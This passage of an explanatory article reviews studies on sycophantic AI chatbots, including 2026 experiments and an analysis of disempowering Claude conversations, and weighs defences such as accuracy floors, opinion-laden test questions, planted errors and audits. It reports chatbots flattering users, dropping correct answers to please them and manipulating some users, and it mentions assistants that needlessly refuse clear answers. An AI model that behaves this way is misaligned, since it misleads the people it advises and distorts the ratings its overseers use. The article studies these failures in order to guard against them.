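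In another of the experiments, the researchers told some of the 801 participants that a person had written a reply and others that an AI had written it. Participants who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, by 0.56 points for competence and 1.09 for morals. But the researchers detected no difference in how much the reply affected participants' views of the conflict. A lower trust score may therefore not mean that users are better protected from influence.

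The main weakness is that the agreeable chatbot was compared with one that condemned everything a user did. A chatbot like that is also a bad adviser, so participants may have marked it down for that instead of rewarding the other for agreeing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, having found that people often took neutral answers as agreement.

### Three weeks of agreement

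Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. To make GPT-4o neutral, they had it answer and then used a second step to remove any language that validated the user. Their largest experiment also included a chatbot that challenged users and a group with no chatbot. Its 1,364 participants were representative of US adults by age, gender and ethnicity. Those with a chatbot were to have 12 conversations with it over three weeks about situations in which they might be acting unwisely, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

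People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, faster than with the neutral chatbot. By the end, participants were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the sycophantic chatbot as from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the chatbot and friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than for the neutral chatbot.

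These gains didn't carry over into the rest of participants' lives. Compared with the neutral group, they felt no better understood by other people and were no more open to being wrong. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others. The researchers had planned to treat that last result as exploratory, and the difference is small, so it needs replicating.

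About 84% of participants with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, and dropout didn't differ significantly between the three chatbots. The study didn't use a trust scale or check whether the advice was correct. But it suggests that OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction could fail, at least if "long-term" means a few weeks, because a developer relying on these participants' helpfulness ratings at the end of the third week would still have favoured the sycophantic chatbot.

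Giving users more control may not help either. In another experiment, 500 people had short conversations with sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, without being told which was which. When asked which one they wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. These people were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Developers might therefore have less incentive to build a flattering chatbot if they ask users which one gave the most useful advice than if they ask which one users prefer.

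The neutral comparison also weakens one part of the earlier result. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. The disapproving chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' study may therefore have caused some of the difference in willingness to make amends, by making people more self-critical.

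### What Claude's users approved of

Experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as holding inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that aren't one's own, or acting against one's values.

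Anthropic illustrates all three with a user who asks whether their partner is manipulative. If the assistant agrees without question, the user's beliefs may become less accurate. If it tells them to put self-protection before communication, it may displace their own values. If it drafts an angry message and they send it unchanged, they may regret it.

A transcript rarely shows what a user values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three types. For example, a user who asks whether to send a message now would be a mild case of handing over an action, while a user who lets the assistant make many decisions in several areas of life would be a severe one.

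When the potential was moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that it had been realized, such as the user acting on a false belief or expressing regret about a message the assistant had written. The paper calls such potential "actualized."

| | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 47 |
| Moderate potential | 1 in 245 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 113 |
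| Severe potential | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs of actual disempowerment | 1 in 2,100 | None found | 1 in 5,600 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

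The figures for the rarest cases are the least certain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but it could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones. If it wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe in the beliefs column, those errors would make up about two thirds of the severe cases there. However, the researchers think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because people may act on bad advice without telling the assistant.

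Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it wasn't just because people rate relationship advice more generously than computer code.

Approval fell below average when conversations showed signs of actual disempowerment in users' actions or value judgements. But it stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, even though some had apparently acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. These users mostly still believed what the assistant had told them, so they had no reason to rate it poorly.

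The study compared different conversations and didn't follow anyone from approval to regret, so it doesn't establish that the drop in approval was a reversal, as Anthropic describes it. The model also often used expressions of regret to identify cases in which users had acted, and people who say they regret something will naturally rate it lower. No one knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

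The researchers also tested whether training would reward the riskier behaviour. Developers often train a "preference model" to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its scores to train an assistant. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the ones scored highest by a preference model that had also been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness. Choosing from more candidates barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the preference model neither reproduced nor corrected the bias in the thumbs data.

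Some of the answers classed as disempowering seem harmless. In one test conversation, a person who had a deadline and hadn't eaten by 1 p.m. asked the assistant to decide what they should do. The preference model favoured an answer that told them to eat and then work for 45 minutes. The alternative gave much the same advice but ended by asking what sounded doable. The researchers' grader classed the first answer as disempowering, although a tired person might reasonably prefer it. So high approval for firm advice is not always a warning sign.

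### Defences and how they fail

**Teams should pair every trust metric with an accuracy metric.** Measuring accuracy alongside approval would show the team that version B is worse, but it might show this too late. By the formula used for planted errors, detecting the difference between 62% and 72% approval takes about 340 ratings per version. Detecting the difference between 80% and 75% accuracy takes about 1,090 answers per version, and experts have to check every one. A team that ends the test once approval is clearly higher will probably launch B before it notices the fall in accuracy.

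Averaging the two metrics doesn't solve the problem, because B would score 73.5 and A only 71. It works better to set a minimum for accuracy, so that no version can launch if it is less accurate than the current one, however popular it is.

The accuracy test can also miss sycophancy completely if its questions are neutrally worded, because an assistant may answer a neutral question correctly but abandon that answer when the user states a different opinion. To catch this, the team can ask each question twice, once with no opinion stated and once with the user favouring a wrong answer. If accuracy falls, say from 80% to 60%, the assistant is giving up right answers to please people. The test doesn't cover questions without a right answer, where a model has the most freedom to flatter.

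**Some measures should stay out of training and product targets.** The insurer could have a separate team measure handlers' RSR and not reward the product team for improving it, so that the product team has no reason to look for shortcuts that raise it.

But this measure needs to affect launches, or the insurer will learn about problems without preventing them. Each time the insurer blocks a launch, the product team learns a little about how to pass. The team can also pass by luck. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing and the team submits 20 bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The insurer should limit the number of attempts and use new cases to retest any version that passes.

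Some testers noticed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the A/B tests. Before testing, a company should decide which results can stop a launch, because deciding is harder once a popular version is ready.

Later ratings can take into account how a recommendation turned out. A handler who approved a recommendation to refuse a claim might change her mind when the customer wins an appeal. The insurer could ask a random half of its handlers to rate recommendations immediately and the other half to rate them after three months. If version B leads by 10 points in the immediate ratings but trails in the later ones, its lead came from answers that only looked good.

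Later ratings help only if users find out what went wrong. Claude users who had adopted a false belief mostly didn't find out, and three weeks weren't enough to put people off the sycophantic chatbot. The insurer could tell handlers the result of an appeal before asking for the rating, but then it should also tell them about the claims that went well. Fewer people will reply to a delayed request, and their ratings will arrive too slowly for a company that releases a new version every month.

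A team that raises trust by making the assistant sound more certain will probably also make users less careful. The insurer can detect this by planting errors in the assistant's answers and checking how many the handlers catch. But if the product team learns which errors are planted, it could add a warning for those types, such as misquoted policy clauses. Handlers would then catch more of the planted errors while missing as many others as before. The insurer should change the types of error regularly and keep them secret from the product team.

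Planted errors also don't help when users can't judge the answer. In the approval example, users would miss the errors in those cases whichever version they had. Planted errors don't measure flattery directly either, since an assistant can agree with a user without making a factual mistake.

Outside auditors could help because developers have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy, which makes people come back. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require tests for it before a model's release. Outside auditors would also have been useful in the Claude study, where Anthropic used its own models to judge its own assistant. Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts, so other researchers can apply the same tests to other assistants.

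An audit before release can miss behaviour that depends on the user. If a model manipulates only 2% of users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, an auditor who reads conversations from 50 random users has a 36% chance of including none of the manipulated ones. The company may also change the model after the audit, or train it on the auditor's questions once they are known. Auditors therefore need access to the version in use and to a sample of real conversations, which raises the same privacy problems as reading logs. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient.

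These defences fail in different ways, so using several is better than using one. If the insurer can use only two, the best choices are probably a minimum accuracy score and a hidden set of test questions in which users state misleading opinions. Neither requires waiting months or deceiving staff.

### Why ratings are still worth collecting

Ignoring users' ratings would also be a mistake. OpenAI still called thumbs data "often useful" after the withdrawal, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, Futurism reports. Users notice when an answer is confusing, too long or about the wrong subject, and they know better than anyone what they were trying to do. Without ratings, a developer has to rely on the judgements of its staff or another model, which are also proxies.

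The approval formula also gives some reason for optimism. If two versions agree with users equally often, the more accurate one gets more approval. Suppose a team has many versions, and accuracy and agreement vary by similar amounts between them. Choosing versions with high approval will tend to lower accuracy only if

0.4 + 0.6 × r < 0

where r is the correlation between accuracy and agreement across the versions. This requires r to be below about −0.67, so the most agreeable versions would have to be much less accurate. That is unlikely among versions that differ in many small ways. It is more likely after heavy training on approval, especially on subjects where users are often wrong, because agreeing with them then means giving wrong answers.

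A developer who ignores ratings and worries only about flattery may make the opposite error and build an assistant that contradicts people unnecessarily or refuses to give a clear answer. People may then stop using it even when it is right, like the doctors who lost more by rejecting correct advice from an AI than by following its mistakes. Feeling understood has some value in itself, and a developer who overrules what users say they want should have evidence that what they want harms them.

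So the developer should look for ratings that depend on quality. In the approval example, users judge correctness in 40% of cases, where version A gets 80% approval and version B gets 75%. A team that counted only these ratings would choose A, the better version. The team could approximate this by giving more weight to ratings from programmers who have run the code, or from handlers who have opened the policy document. It would still need experts for the other 60%, where a thumbs up mostly shows that the assistant agreed with the user.
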